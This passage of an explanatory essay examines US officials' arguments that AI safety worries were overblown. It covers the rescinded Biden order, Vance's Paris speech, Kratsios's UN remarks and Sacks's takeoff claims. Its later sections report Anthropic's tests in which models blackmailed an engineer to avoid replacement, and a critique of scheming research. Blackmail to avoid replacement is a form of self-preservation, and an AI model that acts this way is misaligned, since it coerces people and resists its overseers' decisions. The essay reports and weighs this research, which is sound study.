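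### What Trump's advisers rescinded, kept and rewrote

The revocation changed less than its symbolism suggested, because agencies had already finished much of the work. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." She was referring mainly to studies Biden had ordered across the government, which companies and states could still use.

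| Part of Biden's policy | Position on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and safety tests | Duty in force, quarterly rule only proposed | Duty ended with the order, and Trump's freeze on new regulations halted the rule |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Rule only proposed | The same freeze halted it |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating under the Commerce Department's own powers | Continued, with a new name from June 2025 |
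| Instructions on how agencies use and buy AI | In force | The White House budget office rewrote them in April 2025 |

The budget office's instructions are the clearest case of a rewrite, because Trump singled them out in Executive Order 14179 for revision within 60 days. Under Biden, they had restricted federal uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety. The new version dropped some of those safeguards and some purchasing restrictions, according to Software Improvement Group, a software consultancy. It still required more care for riskier government uses of AI, with minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" uses, and agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers.

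This continuity is less surprising than the rhetoric implies. Givens noted that Biden had built on AI orders from Trump's first term, and one person quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, made the same comparison. The White House's January fact sheet said the first Trump administration had issued "the world's first AI regulatory guidance".

The administration kept looking for harmful rules after it revoked Biden's order. In September 2025 the White House science office asked the public which regulations were hindering AI, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The request followed from the July Action Plan and concerned federal rules in general. Asking companies the same question before revoking Biden's order would have been a sensible way to find out how much it had hindered them.

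### The December order on state laws

In a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws, Trump wrote that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry", and he again credited the revocation to Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). "Paralyze" is much stronger than "barriers", the word he used in January.

As new evidence, Trump wrote that his administration's efforts to remove barriers had "led to trillions of dollars of investments across the country". This does not show that Biden's order had been holding investment back. Trump did not name an investment that anyone had delayed because of the order, and he didn't separate the effect of the revocation from everything else that happened in 2025, including the race among AI companies to build data centers.

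Most of the December order instead concerns differences between state laws. Trump argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a stronger argument than the one against Biden's order. A ten-person company that sells software nationwide may have to study every state's definitions and disclosure forms, while a large rival can give the job to its legal department. Biden's reporting duty was a single national rule that applied to at most 15 large companies.

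Trump did not estimate the cost of complying with state laws, either. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in state legislatures, about the same number Sacks had used in June. Many bills never pass, and a company has nothing to comply with until one does. The order's only specific example is the Colorado discrimination law that Sacks had criticized on the November podcast. Trump gave no example of a model that the law had forced to produce false results. Like his January orders, the December order does not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

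Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department created it in January 2026. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department judged onerous. Thierer's complaint about making AI law by decree could apply here too, although this time Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

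Trump also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. He did not specify what companies would report, or whether it would include the safety test results they had to give the government until he revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

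## Vance in Paris: the case that caution costs more than it prevents

Trump had called safety rules a burden without explaining what the country would lose if AI developed more slowly. Vance tried to explain this in a speech of about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the summit together.

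The Paris summit was the third in a series that began with a focus on safety. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. France had already renamed the event and given much of the program to investment and jobs before Vance arrived. A year after Paris, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" was "clearly a positive development".

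### What he said about safety

Vance made four main points, none of them about catastrophic risk. He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would look after workers.

Vance's best-known line comes from a passage about electricity. In Roll Call's transcript, he complains that friendly countries are losing their industry while "chasing reliable power out of their nations". He then says that the AI future will be won by building, from power plants to chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". He next turns to the physical economy, which he calls "the world of atoms".

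In context, Vance was describing what it takes to lead in AI, not claiming that AI is safe. His contrast between worrying about safety and building power plants is still strange, because the two seldom compete for the same people or money. Someone who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen would not otherwise be building power plants. The two would conflict if safety worries led a government to refuse permits for data centers, but Vance gave no example of AI safety advocates stopping anyone from building anything.

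Vance ended by describing a sword he had held the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and he compared them to AI. The comparison works fairly well for misuse but badly for loss of control, since a sword does nothing when nobody is holding it.

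Vance then conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but he said that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. He didn't say which concerns should stay. Earlier in the speech, he had promised to keep adversaries from getting "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", and he had accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He evidently believed that AI could be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state, but he gave no finding or estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, from any cause.

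### The factual claims

Vance did make some claims that evidence could support or undermine, including that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In support, he cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police content, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. He said that the GDPR burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and that some had blocked European users.

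Vance could have offered better evidence for this. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after GDPR took effect, and that new releases fell by half. A well-intentioned rule can evidently do a lot of damage to small developers.

But the app industry survived, and neither of Vance's examples is a law about dangerous AI. He did not mention the European Union's AI Act by name, although its first bans had taken effect nine days earlier. A privacy law that applies to every small company with European customers is also a poor guide to what a testing rule would cost a few frontier developers. The word "could" makes his claim hard to refute, because for any industry one can imagine a regulation that would kill it. To make the claim testable, he would have needed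 to say which proposed rule was that severe.

Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings". He said he believed that AI makes people more productive, and later claimed, more narrowly, that its most immediate uses in fields from law to medicine "almost all involve supplementing" human work. Even if that was true in 2025, it doesn't support "never", because a tool that helps a lawyer draft contracts now may draft them without her in five years.

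Vance gave a better argument that May in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. He recalled predictions that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, and said the country had ended up with more tellers, doing somewhat different jobs. The number of tellers did rise for decades after cash machines appeared, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. It has fallen since about 2010, as customers have moved to banking on their phones. So the example is evidence against quick forecasts of mass unemployment, but weak evidence about what happens when a machine can do most of a job.

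Vance's most precise claim was that the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028 and that over half would "likely be invested in the United States". He named no source. The American share was plausible, given the size of projects such as Stargate, which Trump had promoted three weeks earlier. But a forecast of investment measures how much people expect to earn from AI, and investors can be right about the profits while leaving the public with the risk, as owners of a chemical plant do when they build it next to a town.

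### The argument, premise by premise

Vance never set his case out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The benefits of AI will be very large.
2. Precautionary regulation would forfeit much of them.
3. Rival countries will not wait.
4. Therefore governments should direct their attention to opportunity rather than safety.

Vance was most direct about the benefits, predicting "a new industrial revolution" comparable to the invention of the steam engine or Bessemer steel, the first steel that could be made cheaply in bulk. Many people who warn about AI agree, and some expect even more. Their fears and Vance's hopes both come from the belief that AI will become extremely capable.

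The claim about precaution is harder to defend. Vance said the AI revolution would "never come to pass" if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. His own example of steam suggests otherwise. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often that Congress passed a safety law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852, with federal inspectors and pressure tests. Deaths from explosions fell, and steam power kept spreading. Regulators can also get it badly wrong, so whether caution forfeits a technology's benefits or only delays them slightly depends on the rule.

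In Paris, Vance only hinted at the claim about rivals. He warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of cheap 5G equipment from authoritarian regimes, plainly meaning China, but he never named the country or said it would overtake America if America slowed down. He made that argument openly in the Douthat interview.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the danger doesn't outweigh the benefits, or if caution would do little to reduce it.

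### Why the probability matters

An example shows how much depends on the missing claim. Suppose faster AI progress would bring new medicines a year sooner, so that a one-year delay would cause 20,000 additional deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and that spending the year on testing would halve the chance of one.

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Average lives saved by the delay | Lives lost to the delay | Better choice |
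|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 20,000 | Move fast |
| 1 in 250 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 20 | 250,000 | 20,000 | Delay |

The benefits of AI are the same in every row. Someone who accepts everything Vance said about the new industrial revolution could still choose any of the three rows, because his speech described what would be lost through delay without addressing the chance of catastrophe.

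The numbers are invented, and changing the others also moves the break-even point. If the testing would cut the danger by only a tenth, a year's delay is worth it only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 50. Vance's conclusion would then be right for anyone who thinks the chance is lower.

Most proposed precautions would also do much less harm than a year's delay. If a company spent one extra week testing a model, the delay would lead to about 385 deaths on the same assumptions. If the testing reduced the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, it would save more lives on average than the delay lost, provided that risk was above about 1 in 2,600. When Vance warned against choosing to "hold ourselves back", he did not distinguish a week of tests from a ban on training new models, although the case against the ban is far stronger.

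### Delay costs lives too

The best defense of Vance's position is that caution also causes deaths, which are easy to overlook. If a new drug poisons a hundred patients, everyone knows whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a drug that arrives two years late don't appear in any accident report. Amodei made much the same point when he talked about his father, who died shortly before the treatment for his illness improved.

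Kratsios gave the best historical example in his 2026 speech in India. He said AI must not go the way of nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that people had "abandoned and left unrealized". After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany began to close its reactors because of safety fears, and replaced much of the lost electricity with coal power, which is more dangerous. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

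A similar argument applies to security. Software companies need capable AI to find flaws before criminals do, and armies may need it to stop an attack. Cautious countries may be less safe if they slow down while reckless ones don't.

These are good reasons to weigh the harm of delay, and safety advocates who leave it out make the reverse of Vance's mistake. But the nuclear example works because engineers had decades of reactor operating records by 2011, so they could compare deaths from accidents with deaths from coal smoke. Nobody had a comparable record for AI systems more capable than those already built. The worst cases for AI are also larger in scale, because a reactor accident can ruin a region, while some AI scenarios leave no one alive to correct the mistake.

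### What the experts had just reported

Vance did not mention the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence published on 29 January 2025, thirteen days before his speech. Governments had commissioned it after agreeing at Bletchley to support a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Both the United States and China took part. The report summarizes research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

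The International AI Safety Report found that evidence of misuse risk had grown stronger in the preceding months. Some new models could write instructions for making pathogens and toxins that were better than plans written by people with doctorates in the field. They could also provide information that experts had trouble finding online. But it was uncertain how much this would help a novice, who would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In cybersecurity, AI systems had found and exploited some software flaws on their own and, with human help, had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

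The experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control in a dangerous way, but they disagreed sharply about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would improve, which affects almost every other forecast.

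Vance could have told the summit that nobody had shown that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker, or that even Bengio's panel thought existing systems could not escape human control. He could then have argued that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating. The panel took that position seriously. It called the difficulty an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may find that the harm has already happened.

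However, the report would have made it difficult for him to treat safety as mere hand-wringing. The panel included both experts who thought loss of control implausible and experts who thought it likely. Such wide disagreement is a poor reason to panic or to assume that the probability is close to zero.

### The declaration and the reactions

At the end of the summit, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused to sign. The signatories called for AI to be open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and promised to cooperate on its governance. They accepted no binding duties and set no tests for dangerous models.

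The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration, though Value the Markets' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* describes China's signature as a surprise that left America "as the outlier". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address hard questions about national security.

Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech, so his reasons for refusing to sign it have to be guessed from his other complaints. He objected to international rules that he thought would strangle the technology, and the administration disliked language about inclusion and sustainability in almost any setting. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about his view of catastrophic risk. The text was so vague that an official who feared an AI catastrophe might have declined to sign it, while one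 who thought the idea absurd could have signed it without giving anything up.

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the day of the speech, the R Street Institute praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that something is safe before they release it. The institute favors "permissionless innovation", which puts the burden on regulators to show harm. That is a reasonable default for most software, because a company can withdraw a bad app and compensate its users, but it is harder to defend for a product whose first serious failure might kill a million people.

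European leaders were less impressed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe, but also promised to cut red tape. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a widening three-way rift over AI, and Fortune (2025) identifies the sides as a hands-off United States, a Europe with strict rules, and a China expanding AI through state-backed companies.

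People worried about catastrophe criticized the summit as a whole. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity" and said governments needed to address the risks faster because the technology was advancing so quickly, a complaint that applied as much to Macron as to Vance.

In 2026, more than a year after Vance's speech in Paris, Pope Leo XIV issued an encyclical on AI. Christopher Hale, a guest on PBS, presented the Pope's call for regulation as a reply to the speech. Vance himself sounded more troubled by then, and Gizmodo described him that May as torn between the Pope's view of AI and that of the investor Peter Thiel.

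### Kratsios at the United Nations

Kratsios went further than Vance in September 2025, during a United Nations Security Council debate on AI. Bengio, speaking by video, said that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people". He listed loss of control and the use of AI in bioweapons and cyberattacks among the dangers.

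The US representative replied that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called 'existential risks'" were "dangers to progress", according to the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. The summary doesn't name him, but *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington foreign policy institute CSIS, attributes the remarks to Kratsios and takes them as a sign that the administration doubts that AI poses large-scale risks.

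That reading seems right. "So-called" casts doubt on whether the risk exists, which Vance had avoided doing in Paris. But according to the summary, Kratsios offered no evidence for his doubt. "Fixation" describes how worried people think, and people can be fixated on a real danger. Grouping existential risk with equity and climate policy also suggests that the three are one political package, though whether an AI system will resist shutdown has nothing to do with anyone's view of equity.

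He also rejected any global authority over AI. In the United Nations summary, he rejects efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", while Axios (2025) gives the phrase as "centralized control and global governance of AI". The first wording could allow looser cooperation, but the second sounds like a rejection of global governance altogether. Axios warned that if AI disasters happen, the United States may be outside any global agreement on handling them.

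Kratsios argued against such control, saying that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Any government that wanted to dominate the others would want to control a world body with the power to decide who may build advanced AI. But tyranny through AI would itself be a catastrophe, as would the Orwellian state that Sacks feared.

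### The China argument

Fear that China would win the AI race drove much of this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American models at a much lower reported cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. An American official in Paris had good reason to think the country's lead was small.

Vance spoke about the problem more candidly with Douthat in Rome, the day after Leo's inauguration as pope. He said he was worried about AI, and imagined a near future in which cybersecurity no longer existed and nobody could assume that a bank account was safe. He had also read "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published in April.

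In that story, a leading American company discovers that its newest AI system has been deceiving it. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down, knowing that a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. The scenario has two endings. If the committee presses on, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, it regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes the choice as one between extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power".

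Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be enslaved by Chinese-controlled AI.

In his answer, Vance treated a pause as something a government might one day need to consider. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, was pleasantly surprised, and in his post *AI #117* he called the comments "remarkably good thoughts". An unscripted answer commits the government to less than a prepared speech does, but it's better evidence of what Vance believed. This one suggests that he left catastrophe out of the Paris speech for some reason other than thinking it impossible.

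His answer also shows that a race with China may be a good reason to accept a risk but is not evidence that the risk is small. In 1942, when American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb before they did, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe did the calculations and concluded that this was extremely unlikely. The fear of Germany gave the physicists a reason to hurry, but they had to work out separately whether the atmosphere would burn.

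A race may even increase the danger, because companies that fear losing have less time to test what they build. And if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, building it first doesn't help much.

### Whether rivals would wait

The argument also depends on China racing toward the same goal. On a later episode of Douthat's podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said it was hard to call it a race because the two countries had very different goals for AI. The episode covered China's interest in robots to fill a labor shortage and its view of America's "AGI fixation". If Chan is right, an American pause on the most powerful systems might not result in China building them first, at least not soon. But China's goals could change, and it might decide to catch up if it saw America stop.

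China's public statements don't settle the matter. It signed the Paris declaration, and its representative called for a consensus on global governance at the Security Council debate. But the declaration imposed no binding duties, so China gave up nothing by signing it, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to slow down.

America can also slow its rivals down. Vance promised in Paris to protect American chips from theft and to keep advanced AI from adversaries. If export controls hold China back by a year, American companies could spend part of that year on testing and still be ahead. Amodei supports chip controls partly for this reason. On this view, a lead is valuable because it gives companies time to be careful, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Vance drew from the competition.

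Speaking to Douthat, Vance objected to America pausing alone. Suppose that if America and China both race, the chance of a catastrophe that kills people everywhere is 10%. If only America pauses, the chance falls to 8%, because China carries on. If both pause, it falls to 2%. Vance could reasonably refuse to pause alone, since that would reduce the danger by only two percentage points and might leave China dominant. A joint pause would reduce it by eight points and leave neither side ahead, but each government would have to be able to check that the other had stopped.

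Kokotajlo's team proposed such an arrangement in a new scenario in 2026, "AI 2040: Plan A". In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway improvements in AI, and AI far beyond human ability arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on controlling it. The weak point is verification, because inspectors can find a large data center by its electricity demand, but it's harder to tell what its computers are doing. Better AI methods might also let a cheater use fewer computers.

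Such a deal wouldn't necessarily conflict with what Kratsios told the Security Council. He rejected control by international bodies, and two governments can inspect each other without an international body, as Washington and Moscow did for decades with their nuclear missiles.

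## Sacks's claim that events had proved the warnings wrong

Vance and Kratsios set catastrophic risk aside without estimating how likely it was, whereas Sacks argued that events had already provided evidence against it. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, he posted about 600 words on X. He described the state of the AI industry as "Goldilocks", meaning just right, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) takes its title from that word.

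### What the post claimed

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full text with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks began with what he thought the doomers had predicted: a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He wrote that the opposite was happening:

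- The leading models were "clustering" around similar test scores, and companies kept "leapfrogging" each other, which he said shouldn't be possible in a rapid takeoff.
- Models were specializing in areas such as coding or math, and none was becoming all-knowing.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.
- Models needed a lot of context and prompting, and people had to check the output and repeat the process to get anything valuable.
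- Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still decided what they should aim for.

Sacks concluded that power over AI would stay spread out. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance between many combinations of people and AI, and not "a single dominant AGI that will turn us all into paperclips". (The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that converts the whole world into them because someone told it to make as many as possible.)

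These claims all appeal to evidence, which makes the post more useful than most of what officials said about AI risk that year. Sacks also hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was "no guarantee" that capabilities would stay decentralized. These hedges fit badly with his opening line, that the doomers "were wrong". If the situation could still change, a forecast that has not yet come true is refuted only if its deadline has passed.

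### What a takeoff is

A takeoff is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

Suppose an AI company needs a year to develop each new model. It then builds a model that can do its researchers' jobs twice as fast as they can, so the next model takes six months. If that one doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, and the one after that six weeks. On these assumptions, the company could develop any number of new models within a year.

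The assumptions may well be false. If each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the last, the extra speed only offsets the added work, and each new model still takes a year. Researchers also need chips and time to run experiments, however quickly they think.

People who write about takeoffs disagree about how fast one would be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, who later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, defined a slow takeoff in 2018 as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster economic growth than any in history.

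They also disagree about whether one system would end up far ahead, which is a separate matter because every leading company could speed up at once.

### Whether the warnings assumed a single runaway system

Some prominent warnings did resemble Sacks's summary. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project in control, though he also wrote a chapter about worlds with many competing AI systems.

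Christiano's warnings did not depend on a single winner. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he imagined people gradually handing decisions to many AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, until nobody can take the decisions back. The 2023 open letter that Bengio signed criticized an "out-of-control race" between AI companies, which presupposes that several are close together. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, whose signatories included Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention a takeoff or any other mechanism.

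A bigger problem for Sacks's claim is that the dates forecast for very powerful AI had not yet arrived. Neither Bostrom's book nor Christiano's essay set a deadline. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vance had read, depicts misaligned superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, more than two years after Sacks's post. For mid-2025 it described AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which is close to what Sacks observed. Amodei had written in October 2024 that very powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than any human would probably arrive within two years, a period with eight months left when Sacks posted.

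Sacks was therefore criticizing a real school of thought, but he treated it as the only reason to worry. None of these forecasts had yet reached its predicted date.

### What the absence of a takeoff could prove

A forecast can lose credibility before its deadline. How much it loses depends on how likely it made the event by now.

Suppose someone in early 2025 believes there is a 20% chance of a rapid AI takeoff, led by one system, within ten years. By August, no takeoff has happened. The illustrative figures below cover 1,000 possible futures, and the takeoff scenario is true in 200 of them.

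| | Scenario gave takeoff a 5% chance by August 2025 | Scenario gave takeoff a 60% chance by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario true, takeoff already visible | 10 | 120 |
| Scenario true, no takeoff yet | 190 | 80 |
| Scenario false | 800 | 800 |
| Belief after seeing no takeoff | 190 of 990, or about 19% | 80 of 880, or about 9% |

Someone who expected the takeoff around 2027 is in the left-hand column and should barely change their estimate of the scenario's probability. Someone who thought the takeoff would probably come by the summer of 2025 should cut their estimate by more than half. The estimate would fall to 1% only if the scenario had made a takeoff by August 2025 about 96% likely, and it is hard to find a prominent warning that put the odds that high.

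Around the same time, Krishnan made a stronger claim than Sacks, writing on X that events had disproved the idea of AGI arriving soon. Here too, a disappointing model is a reason to expect AGI somewhat later, but it can't rule out AGI arriving in two or three years.

The small gap between the companies was further evidence for Sacks's claim. If a takeoff led by one system were coming, one company's lead might already show signs of growing. If a gap this small is 50% likely when the takeoff scenario is true and 80% likely when it is false, seeing it would reduce a 20% belief in the scenario to about 13.5%, a bigger change than in the left-hand column.

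The clustering among AI companies is probably meaningful, because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and companies study one another's products and buy chips from the same few suppliers. To pull far ahead, a company would have to improve faster than its rivals could copy it, and in 2025 none had done so for long.

But a small lead could matter much more once AI does the research. If AI made research ten times faster, a company with a three-month head start could make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival could do the same. The leading company in "AI 2027" is only a couple of months ahead, so the clustering that Sacks saw in August 2025 is what the scenario predicts for the period before AI speeds up research.

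### Dangers that need no takeoff

Even if all of Sacks's claims were true and stayed true, a man with a grudge and a year of college biology would still want a model that could explain why his experiments kept failing. It would not matter to him whether a rival company had a slightly better one. Competition might even help him, because if four out of five companies trained their models to refuse, he could use the fifth.

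Open models make this worse. A company can block a customer who asks its chatbot about pathogens, but it can't take back a model that someone has downloaded, and that person can retrain the model to stop it refusing. If open models really offer 80–90% of the best models' capability, a dangerous ability that only the best models have today may soon be available to everyone. Sacks counted the spread of open models as good news, and it may well be good for small companies and for competition, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent.

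In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI thought the danger was close enough to prepare for. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safety protocols than any of its earlier models (Fortune, 2025). It said it could not rule out that the model would help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. Two days before Sacks's post, OpenAI put the more advanced version of GPT-5 in its "high" category for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

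These warnings concerned risks that companies couldn't rule out, and there was also reassuring evidence. Before OpenAI released an open model that August, its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still fell short of the "high" category. This result supported releasing that model, but it doesn't show how dangerous the next one could be.

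In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. The attackers still made the main decisions, and the model sometimes invented findings, so Sacks was right that people had to check its output. But the attack did not require a takeoff, a superintelligence or a model with its own aims.

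Small-scale loss of control doesn't require a takeoff either. The system in the earlier example that copied itself to avoid a shutdown needed only to be good with computers and to take its instructions too literally. The year's most famous AI experiment tested whether real models would do anything like that.

### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which it placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. The model could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Fortune (2025) reported that in most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair.

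The following month Anthropic published similar results for models from other companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models that way.

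The researchers had worked hard to get these results. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that they had closed off the harmless alternatives. If a model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. But he denied that they had told the model to blackmail anyone, since in every version it could have accepted being replaced.

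The 96% rate is therefore strong evidence about that scenario but almost no evidence of how often blackmail happens in ordinary use. Similarly, a car company can use a crash test to learn what happens to passengers in a crash, but not to estimate how often people crash. The result still matters because companies are giving models access to email, and it shows that a model with that access and a reason to avoid replacement will sometimes choose blackmail.

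Anthropic also reported comparisons that make the study more informative than a single staged result. Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. In another test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This difference could mean that the high rates were not just play-acting, but that interpretation relies on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not be accurate.

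### How Sacks answered, and what the critics had found

On the November podcast, Sacks responded to the blackmail study by complaining that researchers can easily steer a model. In another reply, quoted by Transformer, he said a new British paper showed that such tests rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines".

Sacks was more specific in April 2026, when he said in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times, that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the setup, and that a year later nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild". He is right that the researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail. But blackmail is the only logical result only if the system puts its goal, or its survival, ahead of the engineer's interests, and people run such tests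 to find out whether a model does that.

The British paper is better than Sacks's summary of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. It compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

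Those experiments seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's longest string of signs was 16 signs long, begging for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers were making similar mistakes. They objected to the use of anecdotes, such as the well-known story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher, not the model, had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing. They also complained of missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated language. Researchers may tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and also to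 shut down, then treat any wavering as an attempt to survive. Summerfield's group points out that nobody would see a threat to humanity if conflicting instructions made a model waver in the same way between two desserts.

They largely agree with Sacks about the blackmail study. They noted that the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the study shows that models can behave harmfully but reveals little about how inclined models are to do so.

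But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his. They wrote that they were not dismissing the idea that AI might be scheming or even threaten humanity's existence, and that they wanted better experiments "precisely because we think these risks should be taken seriously". They gave reasons to think scheming was possible in theory, and said their criticisms did not apply to every study. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research told Transformer he felt critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies. The British authors had praised one of his experiments for its strong control condition.

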